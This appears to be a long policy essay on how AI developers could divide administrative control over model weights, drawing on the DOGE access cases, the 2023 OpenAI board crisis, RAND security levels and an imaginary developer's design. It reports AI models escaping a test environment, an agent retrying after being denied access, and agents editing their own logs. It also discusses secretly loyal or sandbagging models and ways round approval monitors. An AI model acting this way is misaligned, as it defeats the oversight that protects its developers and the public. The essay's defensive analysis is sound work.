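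The authority to give orders and the technical control of a system often belong to different people, as they did when San Francisco owned its network but only Terry Childs had the passwords. Giving an order is less reliable than having the password, because somebody has to carry out the order, and that person can refuse, stall or tell a colleague. But an order to weaken a safeguard may not sound improper. An administrator who hears that a new team urgently needs an account on the list of approvers may add it without questioning the request.

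### When a quorum is one decision

Suppose the two administrators who must agree to a policy change both report to the head of infrastructure and do whatever she asks. If there is a 5% chance that she gives a corrupt order, the risk from such orders is 5%, however many of her staff have to agree. If one administrator reports to the head of security instead, both heads have to give the order, and the risk falls to 0.25%. But both heads presumably report to the chief executive, and adding the same 5% chance for him brings the total back to about 5.2%.

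A developer can check how independent its approvers are by finding the lowest-ranking manager above all of them. Employees always share one, because every reporting line ends with the chief executive. The only approvers independent of the chief executive are people he can't dismiss, such as board members or outside volunteers like the key holders at the DNS root.

It is extreme to assume that every administrator would obey. Perhaps only one in five would carry out an order she knew to be improper. If the company has two administrators and needs both, the chance that both would comply is 4%. If it has eight and needs any two, the chance that at least two would comply is about 50%. A larger pool of administrators makes it easier to cover holidays, but it also gives a determined executive a better chance of finding enough people who will comply.

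### Orders from above at the US Treasury

The best recent evidence on how administrators respond to such pressure comes from the US government. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order, with the stated mission of modernising federal technology. The order directed agency heads to ensure that DOGE's central office had "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, according to *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

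The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service runs the systems that most federal agencies use to make payments. Government Executive (2026) reported that a top Treasury official who refused to provide access eventually had to leave his job.

GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) describes the access two DOGE employees then received. One got an account that could view, copy and print data in three payment systems and read copies of source code. For a day, the account could also change data in one of the systems. The access request had switched back and forth between "read-only" and "read/write", and it specified "read/write" when it was approved. Treasury officials called this a mistake and said the employee first logged in several days after they had corrected it. GAO found no evidence that the employee changed anything.

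According to Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity*, Wired reported in February 2025 that a DOGE employee could change the code of two of the Treasury's most sensitive systems. GAO describes much narrower powers. Its account is probably more reliable because it is based on logs and system records, although GAO still calls its findings on access preliminary.

The other DOGE employee had no account, but he had enough authority to see whatever he asked for. The bureau's staff would open any payment system and show him the data while he looked over their shoulders. The bureau can't provide a full list of the systems he viewed, because the logs don't link this kind of access to him. An approval log at an AI developer could have the same gap. It would show that two administrators agreed to a change, but not that an executive had asked for it. Requiring each administrator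 to record who asked for the change would help, if they weren't too afraid to name the executive.

The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO examined. It gave the first employee a laptop before he agreed to its security rules, and he later sent payment information to another agency unencrypted and without approval. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), this may have exposed the data of more than 350 people, and the Treasury's inspector general corroborated GAO's findings in June 2026.

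Courts restricted DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems, but only late and temporarily. A federal court in New York barred DOGE staff from the systems on 8 February 2025, two days after the employee with the account had resigned. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Can Keep Access to Treasury Payment Systems, Court Says* (2025) reported that when the court issued an injunction later that month, it criticised the "chaotic and haphazard" launch of the Treasury's DOGE team. In March, a judge in Washington declined to block access in a separate case. She saw no direct evidence that the mistakes had led to improper disclosure outside the federal government, according to JURIST's *US judge declines to block DOGE team from Treasury data access*. Charalambous's *Judge allows DOGE to access sensitive Treasury payment systems* (2025) reported that by late May the New York judge had allowed four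 DOGE employees access and no longer required the government to ask her before adding others.

A company differs from a government in important ways. A president has legal authority over executive agencies, and officials who complied could reasonably believe they were following a lawful order. But the administrators were in much the same position as a company's would be. Their safeguards were designed for people who request access through the normal process, and the pressure came from the people in charge of it.

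### What happened at the labour board?

Daniel Berulis, a whistleblower who worked on cloud systems at the National Labor Relations Board, has made more serious allegations in a sworn declaration. The board handles disputes between employers, workers and unions. His declaration appears in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

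Berulis says that in March 2025 a superior passed on instructions to give DOGE staff accounts with more power than the board's own chief information officer had. Employees were to keep no record of creating the accounts and were not to resist or deny any request. Berulis could hold high-level access for an hour at most, and needed an approval and a stated reason each time. He says that when staff suggested the read-only roles the board had for auditors, nobody would discuss it. If this is accurate, instructions from above suspended the approval step, the time limit and the audit trail.

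He heard the instructions second-hand, however, and the board disputes the whole account.

| Question | Berulis | The labour board | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did DOGE arrive? | Early March 2025 | First contact on 15 April | Did not examine the period before 16 April |
| Did DOGE staff use the systems? | He infers it from unfamiliar accounts and missing records | No | No sign-ins from 16 April to 25 July |
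| Did data leave? | About 10 gigabytes, contents unknown | No breach | Left to the board's inspector general |

NPR reported the board's denial of a breach, and the dates come from GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026). Berulis concedes he can't prove what data left, and says instructions came in early April to drop a planned report to the government's cyber-incident team. GAO did not cover the earlier period, to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's investigation. That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a Wired story excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

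GAO couldn't check how much access the board had granted in April, because the board had deleted the relevant accounts before the auditors asked to see them. Deleting them was a poor way to treat evidence, but it has little bearing on Berulis's claims, which concern March.

GAO had even less success in its September 2026 audit of six other agencies. Four reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems but did not give GAO enough information to determine the level of access. The other two never told GAO which systems DOGE staff could use. One agency's general counsel disputed GAO's authority to conduct the audit, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Two agencies said they had found no security incidents involving DOGE, but MeriTalk's *GAO* reported that the auditors couldn't verify this without access to the systems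 that track incidents and user activity. GAO insists that it has a statutory right to such records, but in practice it depended on agency leaders to hand them over.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

Leaders' authority can also fail when the people below them refuse to accept it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. OpenAI was then a non-profit with a commercial subsidiary, and the non-profit's board controlled both. A law firm later reviewed the decision and found, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

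The board named an interim chief executive the day it dismissed Altman and replaced her with another late on Sunday. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. By late Tuesday, Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were giving up their seats.

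The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout. But most of the company's employees were about to quit, and the decision would have achieved little without a company to run. A board that orders administrators to restrain a popular chief executive could face the same problem.

Public accounts of the dispute deal mainly with votes, jobs and investors. They don't establish who had administrative rights over OpenAI's systems that weekend, whether Altman had any, or whether anyone tried to change access to the model weights. An administrator ordered to change that access would have had trouble deciding whether to obey, since three people served as chief executive between Friday and Monday. A developer could settle this in advance with a written rule that freezes changes to the highest permissions while the leadership is in dispute.

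### Leaders who no longer need their staff

The employees prevailed because OpenAI could not replace them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, first inside AI companies and eventually in governments and armies. It names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power this way.

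Today, a chief executive who wanted to train a model to serve him secretly would need skilled engineers, and some of them would probably object or tell others. Once AI systems can do the engineering, he could replace most of the engineers with systems that follow his instructions. He could then order those systems to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, so that they serve him while appearing to serve everyone else. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until armies and ministries were using models that would obey him in a crisis.

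The other danger is exclusive access. A company may reasonably restrict a model that is very good at hacking or designing weapons, but its chief executive could claim an exemption and ask for unmonitored use, arguing that this makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal exposure. Employees would find this hard to prevent. If AI also does the research, only a few leaders may know how capable the best model is, and they could instruct a model secretly loyal to them to underperform on tests.

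Automation reduces the number of people needed to carry out a task. Retraining a model for a forbidden purpose, for example, might take twenty people today, even at a company whose written rules require only two. Needing the extra people protects against misuse, but because nobody designed that protection, its loss may go unnoticed.

Forethought recommends information security that withstands "even the most senior insiders". A developer could let people use unrestricted models only through a logged and monitored interface, require several people to approve their use, or avoid training such models at all. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of it. Several people should review the code used to build a model, and the company should store a fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places so that people can detect later tampering.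 Testers should then try to insert a secret loyalty and see whether anyone catches it.

Its proposals on authority include strong independent boards, real influence for employees even after AI could replace them, and contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. It also proposes giving outside auditors and employees from several teams the same research capabilities as the leaders, so that they have a fair chance of detecting a secret loyalty.

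### Who could remove the safeguards?

One objection is that a leader powerful enough to try to seize power could also remove the safeguards. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk for many of them, but replies that one person can't change some, such as the terms of a customer government's contract, and that others become harder to remove once people understand and value them. It also expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who act only if they already have the means. This is plausible, and it suggests taking unused powers away from executives before anybody has a reason to want them.

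Someone can also take control of a safeguard without removing it. Someone has to interpret the rules a model follows, and Forethought considers giving that job to a committee. But if every powerful AI system deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. Audits have a similar problem if the auditors rely on AI systems that may already be secretly loyal to someone. A corrupt executive would also want control of the team that watches for corrupt executives, since whoever appoints its head can choose what it overlooks.

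Preventing exclusive access can also conflict with the standard advice for protecting weights, which is to let fewer people access them. If a developer cuts the number of people with access from 300 to five, theft becomes much less likely, but if those five are the chief executive and his closest colleagues, the company has also created something close to exclusive access. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent parties and monitoring how each one uses them. People can use a model without having its weights, so a developer can pursue both aims, though doing so is more expensive and less convenient.

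The whole argument depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. The danger from secretly loyal models also depends on governments or armies deploying them, though Forethought thinks that exclusive access would be dangerous even without that. Forethought also accepts that methods of detecting secret loyalties may improve as fast as methods of concealing them. But the recommendations on separating duties would also help against an ordinary corrupt executive, so a developer could adopt them without accepting the whole scenario.

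### What binds leaders now?

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive, but this power is weaker at some companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board, which gives directors some independence from management. Neither board controls the servers directly. Directors approve policies and choose executives, and most probably couldn't name the person who can edit the approval rule. Many companies already require the board's consent to dismiss the head of internal audit. Extending that protection to the chief administrators of the access-control system would be a small formal change, and it would make it much easier for them to refuse an order from the chief executive.

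Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, says Anthropic has internal mechanisms meant to keep its own official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully. It also says the company aims to strengthen them in ways that outsiders could more easily trust. Few companies acknowledge that their official decisions might need restraining. But the constitution doesn't describe the mechanisms. They might be committees, which obedient administrators could bypass, or settings in the training system, which an administrator would still control.

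In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Whether these evaluators can examine how the access-control system is administered will depend on the terms of their work. An evaluator could test every new model for a year and never see the list of people who can change the access rules. To examine the system's administration, evaluators would need to read the configuration and logs directly, since GAO's experience shows how little an auditor can establish from what an institution's leaders choose to provide. They would also need protection from being removed by the company if they found something embarrassing. Even then, they could report a bad change but could not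 stop it unless the system's design gave outsiders a veto.

Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Administrators could fall under "internal controls", and an auditor would learn a lot by asking how many people can override each control. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that interprets the phrase narrowly risks only criticism. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. That person would answer to a head of state, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to misuse AI to take power.

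The last restraint is an employee who refuses or reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects staff who report a catastrophic danger if their job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An identity administrator may not have such a job. California's general labour law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law. But adding a name to a list of approvers is normally legal, even for a bad reason, so an administrator who refuses to do it may have no protection.

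An executive's chance of overruling administrators depends heavily on whether those who refuse also report the attempt. Suppose an executive needs two compliant administrators, asks one after another, and replaces each who refuses. One in five complies, as before, and a report to the board or a regulator ends the attempt. If only 5% of those who refuse report it, the executive succeeds about 69% of the time. Requiring three compliant administrators lowers this to 58%. Keeping the requirement at two but making reporting safe enough that 30% of refusers report lowers it to 21%.

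## Can an AI system act as an administrator or a second approver?

Human administrators can refuse an executive's order, but AI developers now give much of their engineering work to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that can change the access rules is an administrator, just as a person would be. A model that checks those changes does part of a second approver's job.

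### How do agents get administrative power?

An agent can become an administrator without anybody deciding that it should. Developers define their servers, networks and permissions in code, so an agent that writes that code is drafting administrative changes. To apply them, it needs either an employee's account or one of its own, called a machine account. Whoever sets up the account may give it broad permissions, because an agent with narrow ones must repeatedly stop to ask for permission.

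Broad access can be very useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two or three days. An employee with that access would probably count as a "sophisticated" insider under Anthropic's 2025 security standard.

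Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Both figures are self-reported, though outsiders may later be able to check such numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let independent evaluators monitor them, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators. But neither figure measures how many agents can change an access rule.

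People can't check everything that 30,000 agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 17,000 full-time staff. Instead, an automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or some 21,000 that month. A second system examines actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. In either case, anyone who can edit the monitor's rules has power over all the agents.

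Agents may also act beyond their authorised scope. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. If an agent that exceeded its authority like this could change the access rules alone, the smallest group sufficient to change them would contain no people.

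An agent's powers can also grow slowly. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, said that an agent that gets more tools can end up doing far more than anyone originally approved, without any single moment that looks like an incident. He also warned that current monitoring is likely to miss an agent that edits its own activity logs. An agent with any other administrative power should therefore have no write access to the logs.

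### Whose agent is it?

In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. They wanted access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a specific user, and log its actions under its own identity.

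If the approval software can't tell agents from people, an employee can satisfy a two-approver rule alone by setting up two agents with approval rights. A simple remedy is to give every agent a named human owner and count its approval as the owner's, so that two agents with the same owner provide only one approval.

An agent that acts for someone should also have no right that the person lacks, and only the rights that the task requires:

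rights(agent) ⊆ rights(owner) ∩ rights(task)

Suppose an engineer is allowed to restart training jobs and read their logs, but not to read the weights. Her agent can restart a crashed job and read its log, but it can't read the weights, however the task is worded. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the second agent can't have more rights than the first. When the engineer changes teams, her agents lose any rights she loses.

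Shared agents can break this rule. If ten engineers share an agent that holds all their combined rights, each can use it to do things that only one of the others is allowed to do. For each request, the agent should use only the rights of whoever is asking. Booth and colleagues also asked how to limit an agent to the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. This may be the hardest question on their list, because engineers who have to guess which rights an agent needs will usually grant too many.

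Short-lived credentials limit the damage if an AI agent's credentials are stolen, as temporary access does for people. But renewing the credentials of 30,000 agents every hour means issuing 720,000 a day, which only a program can do. Whoever controls that program can act as any of the agents, much as the hackers who stole Microsoft's signing key could act as any user.

None of this helps if the owner already has too much power. An administrator who can edit the approver list by herself could give her agent that right without breaking the delegation rule. A developer can make some rights impossible to delegate, and the right to approve access to the weights is an obvious candidate.

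NIST has not settled these questions. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", summarizes the comments and still invites more. In a separate NIST consultation on securing agents, respondents agreed that the existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). One respondent, the telecoms company Ericsson, described agents as "new insiders". NIST has since pointed out that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades, so a developer can give each agent an owner and an expiry date without waiting for a new standard.

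### Does a model count as the second party?

Suppose the developer with the two-approver rule replaces one of the two human approvers with a model. An engineer on the list of approvers files a request and approves it herself, and the model decides whether to approve it too. If the model reliably refuses improper requests, she still can't take the weights alone. But if she also controls the model's instructions, version or permissions, the smallest group that can take the weights falls from two people to one.

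Instructions determine what a reviewing model looks for. Anthropic's course page *AI in the PR review loop* gives example instructions that limit the model to five minor points per review and have it ignore generated files and anything other automated checks cover. These limits are sensible for a busy team, but a person who can add to the list of things to ignore could add the files that contain the access rules. Someone other than the model therefore has to approve changes to its instructions.

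Whoever controls the version chooses which model reviews requests. Most companies choose between suppliers' products, but an AI developer's own staff train the model. Someone who could secretly retrain it might teach it to approve one person's requests, a small version of the secret loyalties that Forethought warned about. The rule may also protect the reviewing model's own weights.

Permissions matter because anyone with the credentials for the model's account can send an approval without running the model at all.

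The table gives a rough idea of how much this control matters. It assumes that each person independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, that honest people always refuse improper requests, and that the model approves one improper request in ten. Whoever controls the model can make it approve anything.

| Who has to approve | Chance that an improper request succeeds |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.25% |
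| One person and a model that she controls | 5% |
| One person and a model that someone else controls | 0.7% |
| Two people and a model that someone else controls | 0.04% |

Even a model that never made a mistake would only lower the third figure to 0.25%, because the person who controls it is as likely to be corrupt as a second approver. If changing such a model took two people, the risk would be about 0.01%, much lower than with a second human approver. The comparison somewhat favors the human approver, because it leaves out that honest people approve things they haven't read properly.

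The requester also writes much of what the model reads. Booth and colleagues' concerns included prompt injection, which is text that leads an AI system to follow instructions it should have ignored. A developer can reduce this risk by having the model look up facts in other systems, such as which project the requester is currently on, instead of relying on her justification.

### When the same model writes and reviews

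In May 2025, Anthropic said it was using Claude to supplement its review of routine code changes, "especially for less sensitive files". One aim was to speed up re-review of small updates to changes that had already passed review. By June 2026, an automated Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes to the company's codebase before they could merge. The automatic review of infrastructure code that Anthropic reported in August probably covers some security settings. Claude becomes a second party only if its approval can replace a person's, not if it only reads and comments on changes.

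If an AI system could act as a second approver, Claude would often be approving its own work. When a model writes a faulty permission rule because it misunderstands how the permission works, another copy of the model may well misunderstand it too. Suppose a model makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 changes. A reviewer who misses 10% of these mistakes would let through one dangerous change in 10,000, while a copy of the model that misses 60% would let through six in 10,000.

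Requiring more copies of the same model to agree doesn't protect against a fault they all share. If there is a 1% chance that training left the model with a hidden fault that makes it approve a certain kind of request, there is still about a 1% chance that all ten of ten copies have that fault. A model from another company would be more independent, but it might have been trained on much of the same data, and that company would control the second approval.

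### Where AI review helps

The best argument for using models is that human review is often poor. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that reviewers skimmed many changes instead of reading them carefully. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer, which now runs on nearly every change. Some of those comments may have been wrong or unimportant.

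Anthropic also tested its reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, so this is an improvement. But Anthropic credits that code to its engineers, so the test is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote. The bugs were also accidents, which may be easier to catch than a change that a dishonest administrator has tried to make look harmless.

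A model doesn't get tired after reviewing 400 legitimate requests. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, cite a burnout figure of 71% among staff who handle security alerts. They also warn that storing everything agents do can become impractically expensive. Storage is less of a problem for access to model weights, because a developer that gets a few hundred requests a week can afford to keep every request, every decision and everything the reviewing model read.

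An executive can't threaten a model with dismissal, either. To overcome its refusal, he has to get someone to change the model, which gives another person a chance to object. But a refusal is of limited use if nobody sees it. If the model wrongly approves one improper request in 50, its errors are independent, and nobody reads its refusals, someone who submits 50 such requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Arora made a similar point about an OpenAI agent that tried another route after being denied access to data on an Australian government website. He thought the system should have treated the second attempt as a warning sign.

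Models are also easier to test than people. Rahman's planted violations take up a human reviewer's time, but a developer can give a model hundreds of them overnight. If it refuses all of 300 improper requests, the developer can be about 95% confident that it would approve fewer than 1% of similar requests. A real attacker's request may differ from the test requests, and the model might recognise a test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A good test result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, and the developer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

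For now, the safest use of a model is probably as an extra approver whose refusal sends the request to a person outside the requester's team. An agent could also do some administrative work on its own, such as closing the accounts of people who have left, if it could remove permissions but not grant them. It might still lock out the wrong employee, and restoring that person's access should then take the usual two human approvals.

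## How could an AI developer divide its highest administrative powers?

Several groups have published plans for protecting model weights from spies and dishonest employees. The plans generally require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and the stricter ones also limit who can change the software that counts the approvals. They largely leave each company to decide who should have the power to override those rules.

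### RAND's five security levels

Most later work builds on the five security levels described in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), for which RAND interviewed about 30 experts. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a formal standard.

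At level 3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the software must have no way to bypass this rule, such as an option to force a change through. Nobody has standing access. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

RAND also treats edits to configuration files that affect security as sensitive actions, which security staff review at level 3 before they take effect. A list of approvers is presumably such a file, so changing it would involve at least one other person. RAND doesn't specify whom that person should report to.

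Level 4, which should stop most operations by state-backed hackers, also requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that gives access to the weights. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. Hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs, and neither one person nor two people together can physically reach the machines without further approval. The network connections themselves limit outgoing data to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years, but RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, which would take two years at most.

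Level 4 also comes closest to constraining a company's leaders. The security team can veto decisions by other departments, and employees have instructions for alerting an outside body, such as the FBI, if a senior official takes part in improper access. At level 5, nobody works on the system unsupervised, and a lost key cannot be recovered. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it.

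RAND's benchmarks don't specify who appoints the approvers, who can shorten the 24-hour delay, or who can take the veto away from the security team. A chief executive who can dismiss the head of security has a good deal of influence over all three. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

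The benchmarks cover theft and imitation of the weights, but not tampering with them. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes matching voluntary US standards against backdoors and secret loyalties. These would matter more against an insider who wants to retrain a model than against one who wants to steal it.

### What later plans add

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's first draft requirements and was published in March 2026 with help from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

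The draft adds guidance to NIST's catalogue of security controls, which has blanks for each organisation to fill in. In one control, the organisation lists the commands that need two people's approval. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of commands to the company, but advise it to concentrate on operations involving the weights and the keys that protect them. The control does not require the company to include changes to the list of approvers.

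For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must come from the highest of five vetting tiers, whose members are rechecked every 13 months. The draft says private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and leaves open whether governments would have to help. Under its adaptation of US government rules for secure facilities, the company's own chief security officer or a site manager accredits each site. The person who certifies the safeguards may therefore work for the executive whom those safeguards are supposed to restrain.

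In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. The division of administrators' powers is not one of their ten most important areas, although an auditing protocol could include it. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and would gain from more auditing. They disclosed this, and RAND told its independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

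### A design for an imaginary developer

Larch is an imaginary developer, used here to illustrate one design. It starts with the rule from the first example, under which any two of eight approvers can release a copy of the weights. One infrastructure department holds most of the seven administrative powers. Larch decides to give each power to a different office.

| Power | Who holds it | What they can't do alone |
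|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Identity team | Replace the key with which an approver signs |
| Approver list and policy | Seven "keepers", three of them outsiders | Make a change take effect at once |
| Enforcing code | A security engineering team, plus an outside firm that reviews the code and builds its own copy | Put a new version into service |
| Keys | Cryptography team | Restore a backup of the decryption key |
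| Logs | An audit firm | Grant a permission or read the weights |
| Machines | Larch's technicians and the cloud provider's | Enter the room that holds the weights |
| Employment | Chief executive and personnel department | Dismiss a keeper or chief administrator without a board committee's consent |

The seven keepers are the most important addition. Four are employees from different departments, and three come from separate outside organisations. None of them is an approver. Changing a rule requires signatures from two of the employee keepers and two of the outside keepers, while using the rule requires two approvals.

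Changing a rule should always require at least as many approvals as acting under it. If releasing the weights took five approvals but changing that number took only two, two dishonest approvers could lower the requirement to two and release the weights without the other three.

In Larch, rule changes include changing the approver list or the number of approvals required, replacing an approver's signing key, updating the enforcing code, restoring a backup of the decryption key, and choosing the keepers. Because replacing a signing key is a rule change, an approver who loses hers can't approve anything for a week or so, which is tolerable with seven others available.

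Every change has a seven-day waiting period. The audit firm notifies all the keepers and approvers directly and issues a dated receipt, and the enforcing software rejects a change whose receipt is less than seven days old. Larch's administrators therefore can't control the notice or the waiting period. A keeper can withdraw a signature until the change takes effect. RAND's 24-hour wait would be enough to stop an overnight attack, but not one that began on the first day of a holiday weekend.

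Larch's systems also send the audit firm a numbered copy of every log entry over a one-way link. Larch can't edit the copies once they're sent, and a missing number shows that someone has withheld an entry.

In an emergency, any security engineer on duty can cancel permissions, disconnect the network or switch off the machines that hold the weights. The engineer can't use these emergency powers to add anyone to a list or give anyone access. Restarting takes two approvers from different departments, so the engineer who stopped the system can't restart it alone.

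### The count before and after

The table shows the smallest number of people needed to get a copy of the weights by each route. The last column shows how many of them the chief executive can't dismiss under the new design.

| Route | Before | After | Outside the chief executive's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary request | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reset approvers' accounts | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Change the list or policy | 1 | 4 | 2 |
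| Alter the enforcing code | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Decrypt a backup | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Tamper with the machines | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Order staff to do it | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Use emergency access | 1 | No route | – |

Control of the logs has no row because it doesn't release the weights. The smallest group that could release them was min(2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1) = 1 before the change and is min(2, 4, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3) = 2 after it, so one person can no longer bypass the two-approver rule. Requiring a third approval would not raise the minimum, because two people could still release the weights through the code or the machines.

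Two people can alter the code if one works in Larch's build team, the other works at the outside firm, and both insert the same change. The keepers would see two matching copies and sign. Two technicians, one from each employer, can also enter the machine room together. RAND's level 4 is stricter here, since it requires further approval even for a pair.

The number of possible pairs also matters. Suppose that twelve administrators could each act alone before the change, and that every person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one of the twelve was corrupt is about 11%. Under the new design, the eight approvers form 28 possible pairs. If six people at each firm can alter a build, there are 36 pairs with one person from each firm, and ten technicians from each employer form 100 such pairs. The chance that both members of at least one pair are corrupt is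 about 1.5%. Most of that risk comes from the technicians, and the keepers add almost nothing. Allowing only four technicians from each employer into the room would lower the total to about 0.8%.

These counts apply only to copying. Larch would have to make separate tables for retraining the model and for switching off its monitoring, and add both to the list of actions that need approval.

### Four tests

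One rogue administrator can't obtain the weights, whichever power he holds, but he could, for example, lock the approvers out of their accounts or use the emergency route to stop the company's work for a day. Larch has deliberately made it easy for one person to stop things, so it will have more interruptions, some of them malicious. This is a reasonable trade-off for a company that fears theft more than lost time.

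The chief executive can't change Larch's rules without two outsiders, but an ordinary request needs only two employees, and he can order them to approve it. With eight approvers to ask, he has about an even chance of finding two who will obey, as in the earlier example. Larch can fix this by also requiring one outside keeper to approve any copy that leaves the protected machines. Copies between those machines would still need only two approvals, since the weights would stay under the same rules. The chief executive would then need the approval of at least one person he can't dismiss, whether to change the rules or to copy the weights off the protected machines.

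He could still try to get rid of the keepers, for example by persuading the board committee to dismiss the employees and by cancelling the outsiders' contracts. But the number of signatures required doesn't fall when a seat becomes empty. Dismissing enough keepers would therefore prevent any change to the rules, which would help him only if he wanted to stop other people from changing them.

Under the same arrangement, accidentally losing the keepers in two outside seats would prevent any change, although approvers could still use the weights under the existing rules. If each seat has a 2% chance of falling vacant every year and nobody fills it, the chance of having two empty outside seats within ten years is about 9%. If Larch fills every vacancy within three months, the chance is about 0.3%.

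Larch also needs a way to recover if two seats fall vacant at the same time. It could let a majority of a seven-member board and the remaining outside keeper appoint replacements after a 60-day wait. This creates another route to the weights, but it takes five people, so it doesn't lower the minimum number needed to reach them. But someone has to certify that the seats are really vacant, and the audit firm should do that.

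The design protects poorly against a hostile cloud provider. A provider that owns the building can send two of its own technicians to change the lock. Encrypted memory would help, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor for part of their protection. Larch could keep its best models in a building it owns, at considerable cost. RAND's level 4 already rules out any cloud service that doesn't give the developer at least a separate room.

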